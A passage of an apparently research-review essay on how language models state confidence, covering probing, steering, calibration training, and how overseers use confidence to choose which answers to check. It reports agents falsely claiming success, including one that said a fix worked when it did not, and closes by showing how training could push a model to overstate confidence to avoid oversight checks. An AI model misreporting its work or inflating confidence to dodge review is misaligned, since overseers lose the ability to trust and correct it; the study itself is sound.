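The cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't use it when it states its confidence as a number.

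The small cosine is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular weights can also produce identical predictions. For example, if two activations always have the same value, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second will agree on every question, even though their weights have a cosine of 0.

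To test for hidden overlap between the signals for accuracy and stated confidence, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, so the two signals do seem largely separate. But we would expect this result whenever a model's stated confidence has little to do with its accuracy, whatever the reason. The fact that a probe could predict accuracy at all is more informative.

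They also report that the two directions were opposed, with a cosine of −0.63 in one layer, when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to the reasoning, but the prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that models rate their answers more accurately after reasoning.

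### Steering the stated number

Activation steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does. Researchers average the activations from cases of high stated confidence, subtract the average from cases of low confidence, and add a multiple of the difference $v$ while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should raise the stated confidence and a negative one should lower it. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean confidence on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, 18% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and 86% at $\alpha = 0.75$. Miao and Ungar had added notes to the prompt to get high and low ratings for the same question, and some of these notes told the model to keep its confidence below 20 or 30. The direction may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

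Steering directions taken from base models also changed stated confidence in the instruction-trained versions. The instruction-trained Llama stated an average confidence of 88%, and steering with the base model's direction lowered this to 11%. The mechanism for stating low confidence therefore remains after instruction training. This experiment did not test whether the signal that predicts accuracy also remains.

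Miao and Ungar then combined the probe with steering. For each problem, the probe estimated the base model's chance of success, and they chose the $\alpha$ that would make the stated confidence match that estimate. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B.

These gains come mostly from the probe. Steering made the model write the number that the probe had produced, which a program could have printed directly. The experiment shows that a probe trained on enough graded answers can extract a good estimate of success on mathematics problems from the model's activations, but not that the model itself can access this estimate.

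### When the model forms its rating

Stated confidence depends on something the model works out about its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines where this happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt gave a question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. A model can't look ahead in its text, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

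Steering at the line break after the answer changed the confidence rating, but steering one token later had no effect. The most effective layers for steering at the line break were earlier than those for steering just before the rating. The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence trial. The rating fell, although the question and answer in that trial stayed the same. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote the rating changed little. The model seems to assess an answer as it finishes writing it and retrieve that assessment later.

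The assessment contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75).

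Kumaran and colleagues also found that probes could predict correctness from activations at places where steering had no effect. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A probe also cannot show that the information it finds is about the model's own errors. A probe trained on graded answers may learn that questions about obscure people are hard, and the activations of any model that can process the question will indicate whether it is about an obscure person. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe is open to this objection because it uses activations from before the model answers.

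### Components that inflate confidence

A model may also report its errors badly because something pushes its stated confidence up regardless of the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a mechanism in two instruction-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and measured which of the model's components changed its preference for high ratings over low ones.

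A small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, largely recurred across three question sets. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Tests with substituted answers suggested that these components respond to whatever answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

The search used only cases in which confidence dropped sharply when the correct answer replaced the model's own. This drop is understandable because the model had not chosen the correct answer and may have thought it unlikely. The components could therefore partly reflect a preference for the model's own answer, like the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

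Steering the ten most important components reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to as little as 0.020. But much of the improvement seems to have come from lowering confidence on everything.

| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

The answers were the same at every strength, so the uncertainty term in the Brier score did not change. Between strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, calibration improved but the Brier score got worse, so the ratings almost certainly became less informative about which answers were right. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC. They did not examine base models either, so preference training may have created these components, strengthened them or left them unchanged.

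### Why a squared penalty rewards the true chance

Retraining is a more direct test of whether a model can report what it knows, but it needs a penalty that the model can't reduce by exaggerating. Suppose an answer has a chance $\eta$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $p$. Under the Brier score, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $p^2$ if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

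$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the penalty is lowest when $p = \eta$. If $\eta$ is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%.

The squaring matters. If the penalty were the distance between confidence and result, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 at a stated confidence of 70%, but only 0.30 at 100%. A model trained on that penalty would learn to state 100% confidence in every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

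The chance $\eta$ depends on what the model can tell apart. If it can only recognise that a question is about chemistry, the best confidence it can state is its success rate in chemistry. Any ability to tell its right chemistry answers from its wrong ones will lower the penalty further, but the penalty can fall a long way before the model learns to do this.

Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could learn to state its confidence. Their fine-tuned GPT-3 stayed moderately calibrated when the questions changed, and they present evidence that this calibration depended on pretrained representations that correlate with the model's uncertainty about its answers. However, they used success rates as training targets, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *ConfTuner* as the model's average accuracy over a group of similar questions.

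### Rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning

Later researchers added the Brier penalty to the reward for correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this method RLCR. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

A model that states its true chance $\eta$ of being correct receives an average reward of $\eta - \eta(1-\eta) = \eta^2$. This reward rises with $\eta$, so choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct would lower it.

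Log loss also favours the true chance, but it fails here. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward at the true chance is

$$\eta + \eta \ln \eta + (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$$

which is negative for any chance between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Damani and colleagues observed this on a toy task. The model trained with the logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated and never right. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

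*CALIBER* compares several rewards on the same 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, using Cohere models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. In the CALIBER method, the model states its confidence both before reasoning and after answering. Training moves the first rating towards the model's success rate on the problem and the second towards the correctness of that particular answer. The table shows scores for the second rating on new problems of the same kind.

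| | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76% | 0.208 | 0.64 | 75% | 0.137 | 0.61 |
| Reward for correctness only | 79% | 0.211 | 0.50 | 83% | 0.162 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 79% | 0.092 | 0.75 | 83% | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| CALIBER | 78% | 0.028 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.80 |

Rewarding correctness alone made stated confidence almost useless for finding errors, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Adding the Brier penalty improved both calibration and discrimination while barely reducing accuracy. The researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same problems on which they report results, so the figures make the methods look slightly better than they are.

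A method that collected confidence ratings only before the reasoning tied with CALIBER on ECE, at 0.023 for the 30-billion-parameter model. But its AUROC was 0.51, which means the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

Reinforcement learning has a weakness that limits how much of the confidence scale a model learns to use. If a model chooses among confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_i$, and value $i$ earns an expected reward $u_i$, then the gradient that changes the model's preference for that value is

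$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward. A model that writes "40%" once in a thousand answers gets only a thousandth of the push towards it, however much better "40%" would have been. Wang and colleagues use this result to explain why models' ratings stay bunched near the top.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is the supervised training described earlier, done before reinforcement learning and with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. The training used only mathematics.

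| | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59% | 0.344 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues also plot AUROC during RLCR training and report that it did not improve. But in their test results, AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.82, so the bunching of stated confidence near the top evidently did not stop the model from learning to rank its answers. On other subjects, ECE fell by more than half after the combined training, but AUROC rose by only 0.06.

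### A few minutes of supervised training

ConfTuner applies the Brier penalty without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the method then looks at the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible rating from 0 to $N$. The loss is the penalty for each rating, weighted by its probability:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on its smallest term. The loss therefore pushes the model towards always writing the rating nearest to its true chance of being right.

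Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Training took about four minutes. The table shows average results on four other question sets, which cover trivia, everyday reasoning, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% → 64% | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
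| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 63% | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 60% → 59% | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Such brief training on other questions is unlikely to have taught the models much new about their errors. A comparison with P(True) supports this. Before ConfTuner, Llama's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.59 across all five question sets, including HotpotQA, while its P(True) averaged 0.67. After ConfTuner, its stated confidence also averaged 0.67. Training made stated confidence about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones as a signal the model already had, which is what we would expect if the model had been reporting its sense of its errors badly.

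Showing a model a record of its past confidence ratings can make it less overconfident without making it better at telling which of its answers are wrong. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 50 questions and rate their confidence in each answer. They scored the ratings with a strictly proper scoring rule and put the resulting record, with a running verdict such as "overconfident", in the prompt for later questions. When the models reasoned before answering, adding the record lowered average ECE from 0.166 to 0.130, but AUROC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.68. In OpenAI's o3-mini without the instruction to reason, ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.080 and AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68.

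### A failed attempt with Gemma 3 4B

Supervised training on confidence can also fail completely. For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli registered the experiment's method and success criteria in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli turned the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

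After training, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. Both before and after training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low targets, so the model could keep its training loss low by always writing a high number.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.50, so learning the format can't explain the gain. The model trained on unshuffled targets stated 5% confidence in about half its answers and 95% in the other half. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second, which implies an ECE of about 0.18.

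The second result fits the explanation that models report their errors badly, since probes had already found the information in this model. The evidence is exploratory and comes from one model and one training run. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both experiments, so wrong answers in the training data can't be the main cause. The answers also changed, so some of the increase in AUROC may come from errors that were easier to spot.

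The title describes the targets as self-consistency, but they are based on counts of right answers, which require an answer key. Training on agreement among the ten answers instead would have taught the model to state high confidence in any mistake it makes every time.

On MMLU, the retrained model's score also rose from 54% to 77%, and its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62. These figures are weak evidence, because a 23-point gain from training on trivia is hard to believe, and the versions wrote their answers in different formats, which Cacioli read with a different program for each.

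### Unfamiliar tasks

If training teaches a model to report what it knows about its errors, the benefit should carry over to new subjects. *CALIBER* trained its models only on mathematics and also tested them on expert science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions. The table compares the models before and after CALIBER training.

| | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
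| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell everywhere, but discrimination improved much less consistently. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three-quarters, yet the model became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It had learned to state lower confidence, which lowers ECE on any test where it does badly. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was about 5%, the larger model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 40 points.

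The larger model's result on TriviaQA is the best evidence in this group for real self-knowledge. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.86, even though success rates for different types of mathematics problems can't help a model rank its trivia answers.

ConfTuner had no such effect when Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.190 to 0.100, but AUROC stayed at 0.60. The two studies differ in model size, training method and whether the model reasons at length, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

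### Self-knowledge or learned success rates?

A model can look fairly good at spotting its errors without assessing individual answers. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 geography questions and 40 of 100 chemistry questions right, and states 90% confidence for every geography answer and 40% for every chemistry answer. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.77, although it can't tell a right chemistry answer from a wrong one. Most of the AUROCs after preference training are no higher than 0.77.

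Part of the improvement seems to come from the question alone. The Llama model trained with ConfTuner had an average AUROC of 0.64 when it stated its confidence before answering and 0.67 when it answered first. A model that can predict which subjects it does well on still has a useful kind of self-knowledge.

Another test is whether a different model can rate a model's answers as well as the model itself can. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rate answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the questions and on how plausible the answers looked. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o had no training in rating its answers, but it shows that better ratings are possible without that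 access.

Some evidence also suggests that models assess the particular answer. The transplanted activations in Gemma 3 27B changed its rating while the question stayed the same. On the three unfamiliar question sets, CALIBER's smaller model raised its confidence between the early and late ratings by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. A model that relied only on its success rate for each type of question would not show that difference, because the type doesn't change while the model is answering. But the changes were small, so most wrong answers kept nearly the confidence they had at the start.

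## Which calibration errors matter for oversight?

An overseer who cannot check every answer can use a model's stated confidence to choose which ones to check. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, usually matters more for that choice than calibration. Constant overconfidence is easy to correct if someone has graded enough similar answers. Calibration errors are worse when they leave wrong answers among the most confident ones, or when they change with the questions.

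### The review decision

Suppose an overseer has time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers from model A or model B, the two examples from the first section. Each model has made 200 errors. Model A states its lower confidence, 95%, for 400 answers, and checking those catches 170 errors and misses 30. Model B states 80% for every answer, so the overseer has to choose at random and catches about 80. The overseer catches more than twice as many errors with A's confidence, even though A is badly overconfident and B is perfectly calibrated.

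Calibration matters when the overseer also has to decide how many answers to check. If a check costs $c$ and a missed error costs $L$, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right is worth checking when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If catching an error is worth ten checks, the overseer should check every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. The table is based on the assumption that a check always finds the error.

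| | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost, in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, taken at face value | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Model A, relabelled | 400 | 30 | 700 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Both of A's confidence levels are above 90%, so an overseer who believes them checks nothing. If the levels are relabelled with their actual accuracy, 95% and 57.5%, A's result changes from the worst to the best.

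### What a correction table can repair

A correction table lists how often a model was right at each level of stated confidence. It can correct a gap of any size between stated confidence and accuracy, as long as the gap stays the same on new questions.

A table can't restore lost discrimination. If further training made model A state 99% confidence in every answer, the table would change every 99% to 80%. A would then be no more useful than B, and checking 400 answers would catch about 80 errors instead of 170.

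A table also can't show which confident answers are wrong. Model A's other 30 errors are among the 600 answers it gave with 99% confidence. The overseer can learn from the table that 5% of these answers are wrong, but would have to check 20 of them on average to find each error, compared with 2.4 of the less confident answers. If missing an error were as bad as doing 100 checks, the overseer would have to check all 1,000 answers, and A's confidence would save no work. When missed errors are very harmful, the error rate among the most confident answers therefore matters more than AUROC, which averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers.

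Preference training can also create offsets that change with the topic, as tests by He and colleagues showed for token probabilities. A single table fitted to a mixture of topics can then be wrong for each of them. Separate tables would solve this, but only if the overseer has graded answers on each topic.

The offset can also change within a topic. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a short irrelevant passage. The models rated each problem's difficulty in a separate request. An overseer could use these difficulty ratings in the same way as stated confidence.

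| Model's rating of the original problem | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% |

A correction table fitted to the original problems would be 18 points too high for the easiest quarter and 6 points too high for the hardest. An overseer who skipped the problems rated easy would therefore miss much of the damage. Part of the difference arises because the models had never solved 42% of the problems in the hardest quarter even without the passage, so their results on those couldn't get worse. The pattern was weaker when Akimitsu excluded such problems.

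Checking whether an answer follows from its reasoning wouldn't help much either. The answer followed from the written reasoning in 85% of responses when the problem included the irrelevant passage, and in 86% when it didn't.

### Thresholds when the questions get harder

An overseer may accept every answer above some confidence threshold and check the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such thresholds work when question difficulty changes. The study used token probabilities, not stated confidence, from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice science questions.

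Their starting point is a method called conformal risk control. It uses graded answers to find the most permissive threshold that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit, here 10%, with 95% confidence. That takes more than an observed error rate under 10%. If $n$ accepted answers include no errors at all, the true error rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which first falls below 10% at $n = 29$.

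When the new questions resembled the graded ones, 85% of Qwen3-4B's answers passed the threshold, and 7% of those were wrong on average. The error rate exceeded the limit in 11% of repeated trials, more than the intended 5%. The researchers then set thresholds using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and tested those thresholds on a set where half the questions were hard.

| Share of trials over the 10% limit | Difficulty defined by the model's own probabilities | Difficulty defined by another model's | The latter, with a threshold for each difficulty |
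|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 39% | 7% |

The second column is better evidence than the first. If "hard" means that the model gave its answer a low probability, a shift towards hard questions also shifts the probabilities that the threshold is applied to.

This problem is most serious in a test where the researchers set thresholds on easy questions only and applied them to hard ones. When the model's own probabilities defined difficulty, the measured error rate was zero. Salem and colleagues warn that this result holds almost by construction, because hard answers were defined as those with low probabilities and the threshold rejected them all. When another model's probabilities defined difficulty, Qwen's threshold accepted some hard answers, and 23.3% of those were wrong, more than twice the limit.

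The opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers, wastes effort. A confidence threshold set on hard questions rejected every answer to the easy questions, although fewer than 1% of those answers were wrong.

A new prompt can have a similar effect. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of accepted answers were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of answers accepted from 67% to 36%.

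Salem and colleagues' method, which combines thresholds for nested groups of questions, kept the error rate below the limit in every trial for Qwen and Llama. However, it accepted only 48% of Qwen's answers, and a single threshold that accepted the same share protected each difficulty group about as well. An overseer can therefore limit errors on harder questions by accepting fewer answers, but needs graded examples of those questions to know how many to accept.

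### How people read a model's confidence

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to expressions of certainty and doubt from an imaginary assistant that answered questions about obscure capital cities. In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the beginning of each answer and chose whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the assistant about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and looked up hedged answers about as often.

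They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", about 90% of the time. Training that favours plain statements over hedges can therefore make users more confident even if the model's answers include no claims of certainty.

In the next experiment, three other groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

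| | Right choices in the rounds with misleading wording | Right choices in the later, calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers stated with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers stated with doubt | 66% | 98% |

Participants recovered fully from Marvin's misplaced doubt but not from its misplaced certainty. This suggests that confident errors do more lasting harm, though the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Some lasting distrust was also reasonable, because nobody had told participants that Marvin's wording had become reliable.

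In the early rounds of Zhou and colleagues' study, people accepted 81% of the answers Marvin stated with certainty, though only 66% of those answers were right. The paper concludes that people relied too much on Marvin's certainty, but the scoring rewarded them for it. Relying on such an answer earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earned zero. People who didn't know the capitals would have done better to rely on all of those answers. The same behaviour would be harmful in a task where making a mistake was much worse than having to check.

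*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's token probabilities or P(True). Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

| | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
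| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

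However, the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. Across the exam experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, they were right only 33% of the time. An overseer benefits from better-expressed doubt only if they can check the answer.

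### Whether reviewers can spot the error

Even a well-chosen check fails if the reviewer finds a wrong answer convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well a model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right.

In their test, a rater judges each answer twice, once without the justification and once with it. This sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the average accuracy of the second judgment, with equal weight for each group:

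$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right)$$

"Accepted" and "rejected" refer to the first judgment. A rater who accepts everything scores only 0.5, however accurate the model is.

Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final release. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 points on school mathematics, but verifiability changed little. On those mathematics problems, verifiability was highest after SFT and fell after DPO, mainly for wrong answers. Among Tulu's wrong answers that raters had first accepted, the share they recognised as wrong after reading the justification fell from 72% to 60%.

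If an overseer's success at spotting errors fell by the same amount, the overseer would catch about 102 of the 170 errors in model A's less confident answers, instead of 122. Better justifications for wrong answers can therefore undo some of the benefit of good discrimination.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers look more convincing. Another possibility is that a more accurate model's remaining errors are harder to spot. The estimate also rests on few answers, because the final Tulu model got at most 88 of the 200 problems wrong.

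The raters were three language models, not people. In a check with 19 students on 40 competition problems, the models agreed moderately well with students who had read the justifications. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one, so the justifications did not appear to help them.

Rewriting the least confident answers to sound uncertain barely improved verifiability. The best policy was usually to hedge every answer or none, because the models' confidence didn't identify the errors well enough. New information helped more. Comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem raised the score by 0.03 to 0.08 on school mathematics, and fact checks from a stronger model raised it by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

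### Agents that predict their own success

Checking requires more effort when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to fix software or search the web. An overseer would therefore benefit if the agent could predict whether its work had succeeded.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested models' confidence in their own solutions to 100 difficult software tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a fresh copy of the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

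| | Actual success rate | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Correcting GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates reduced its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The researchers probably fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks, since luck alone typically moves the success rate in a sample of 100 tasks by about five points, which is more than the remaining error. Even a perfect correction would leave the AUROC at 0.58, so the corrected reviewer would be much like model B.

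Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount for working and failed solutions, so the new prompt only reduced the offset. For the other two models, they fell more for failed solutions, and AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With so few tasks, those gains could be due to chance.

A study of web research found the opposite. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long searches and difficult exam questions. Final confidence averaged 65% and had an ECE of 0.34, but its average AUROC was 0.85. A correction table can largely repair this kind of overconfidence.

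Task type doesn't fully explain the contrast, because three of these models also had final AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87 on command-line tasks. A more likely reason is that these agents rated their own work after seeing the results of their searches and commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only the finished code.

Confidence separated successes from failures well, but many failures still had high confidence. If an overseer checked every run with a final confidence below 90%, 88% of the checked runs would be failures, and the overseer would find 76% of all failures. At the average failure rate of 62%, the overseer would check about 535 of 1,000 runs and find 471 of the 620 failures. About 149 (32%) of the 465 unchecked runs would be failures.

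Confidence was much less useful partway through a run. At the halfway point, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, apparently because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. Li and colleagues got better results by restarting runs that ended with low confidence than by intervening when confidence dropped during a run.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on programming tasks before attempting them. All of the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5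 became more selective and earned more, although its AUROC did not improve. Correcting overall overconfidence can therefore be valuable when the decision is whether to act at all.

### When agents only report success or failure

Agents often report that they have finished a task but give no probability of success. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks and admitted failure 142 times. The stronger one, based on Qwen3.7-Plus, solved 290 and never admitted failure.

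The stronger agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. But the stronger agent claimed success almost as often when it failed (64 of 71 tasks, about 90%) as when it succeeded (267 of 290, about 92%), so its claims were almost no help in identifying which tasks had failed. The weaker agent claimed success on 85% of its successes and 48% of its failures, so its reports were more informative even though its claims of success were more often wrong.

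More capable agents don't always report their failures this badly. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that control robots. The agent Astra claimed success on only 3 of its 20 failed attempts, while two agents based on Claude Opus did so on 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. About 5% of Astra's success claims were false, compared with about 27% for each of the other two.

False reports of success can be hard to notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69% of the unfaithful claims it found as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent raised a program's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 results.

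### Answers that nobody can check

Without graded answers, an overseer can't fit a correction table, or measure discrimination to tell whether the model resembles A or B. This is a problem where a reliable confidence signal would be most useful, such as for a research plan whose results will take years or an analysis that no available expert can assess.

A table from similar tasks with known answers is a risky substitute, because tasks that people can check are often easier. In Salem and colleagues' tests, moving from easy to hard questions let too many errors through.

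Experts could grade a random sample of the answers above a threshold, but strict limits on the error rate require large samples. By the formula above, 29 accepted answers with no errors are enough to support an error rate below 10%, and 299 are enough to support one below 1%. With 25 graded answers from the new question set, the threshold in the conformal study accepted none of Llama's answers. It accepted 28% of them with 50 graded answers and 70% with 500.

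### When a model has a reason to misstate its confidence

Calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that a model will report its confidence honestly when an honest report would put it at a disadvantage. Low stated confidence has no consequences on most test questions, but in oversight it triggers a check that may expose a mistake.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and the overseer checks every answer with stated confidence below 90%. Training applies a Brier penalty to the stated confidence and deducts one point whenever a check finds an error. If the model states 60%, the overseer checks the answer, and the model loses 0.4 points on average from the check. If it states 90%, it avoids the check and adds only $(0.9-0.6)^2 = 0.09$ to its expected Brier penalty. Training would therefore favour overstatement, even though the same model might be perfectly calibrated on questions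 nobody reviews.

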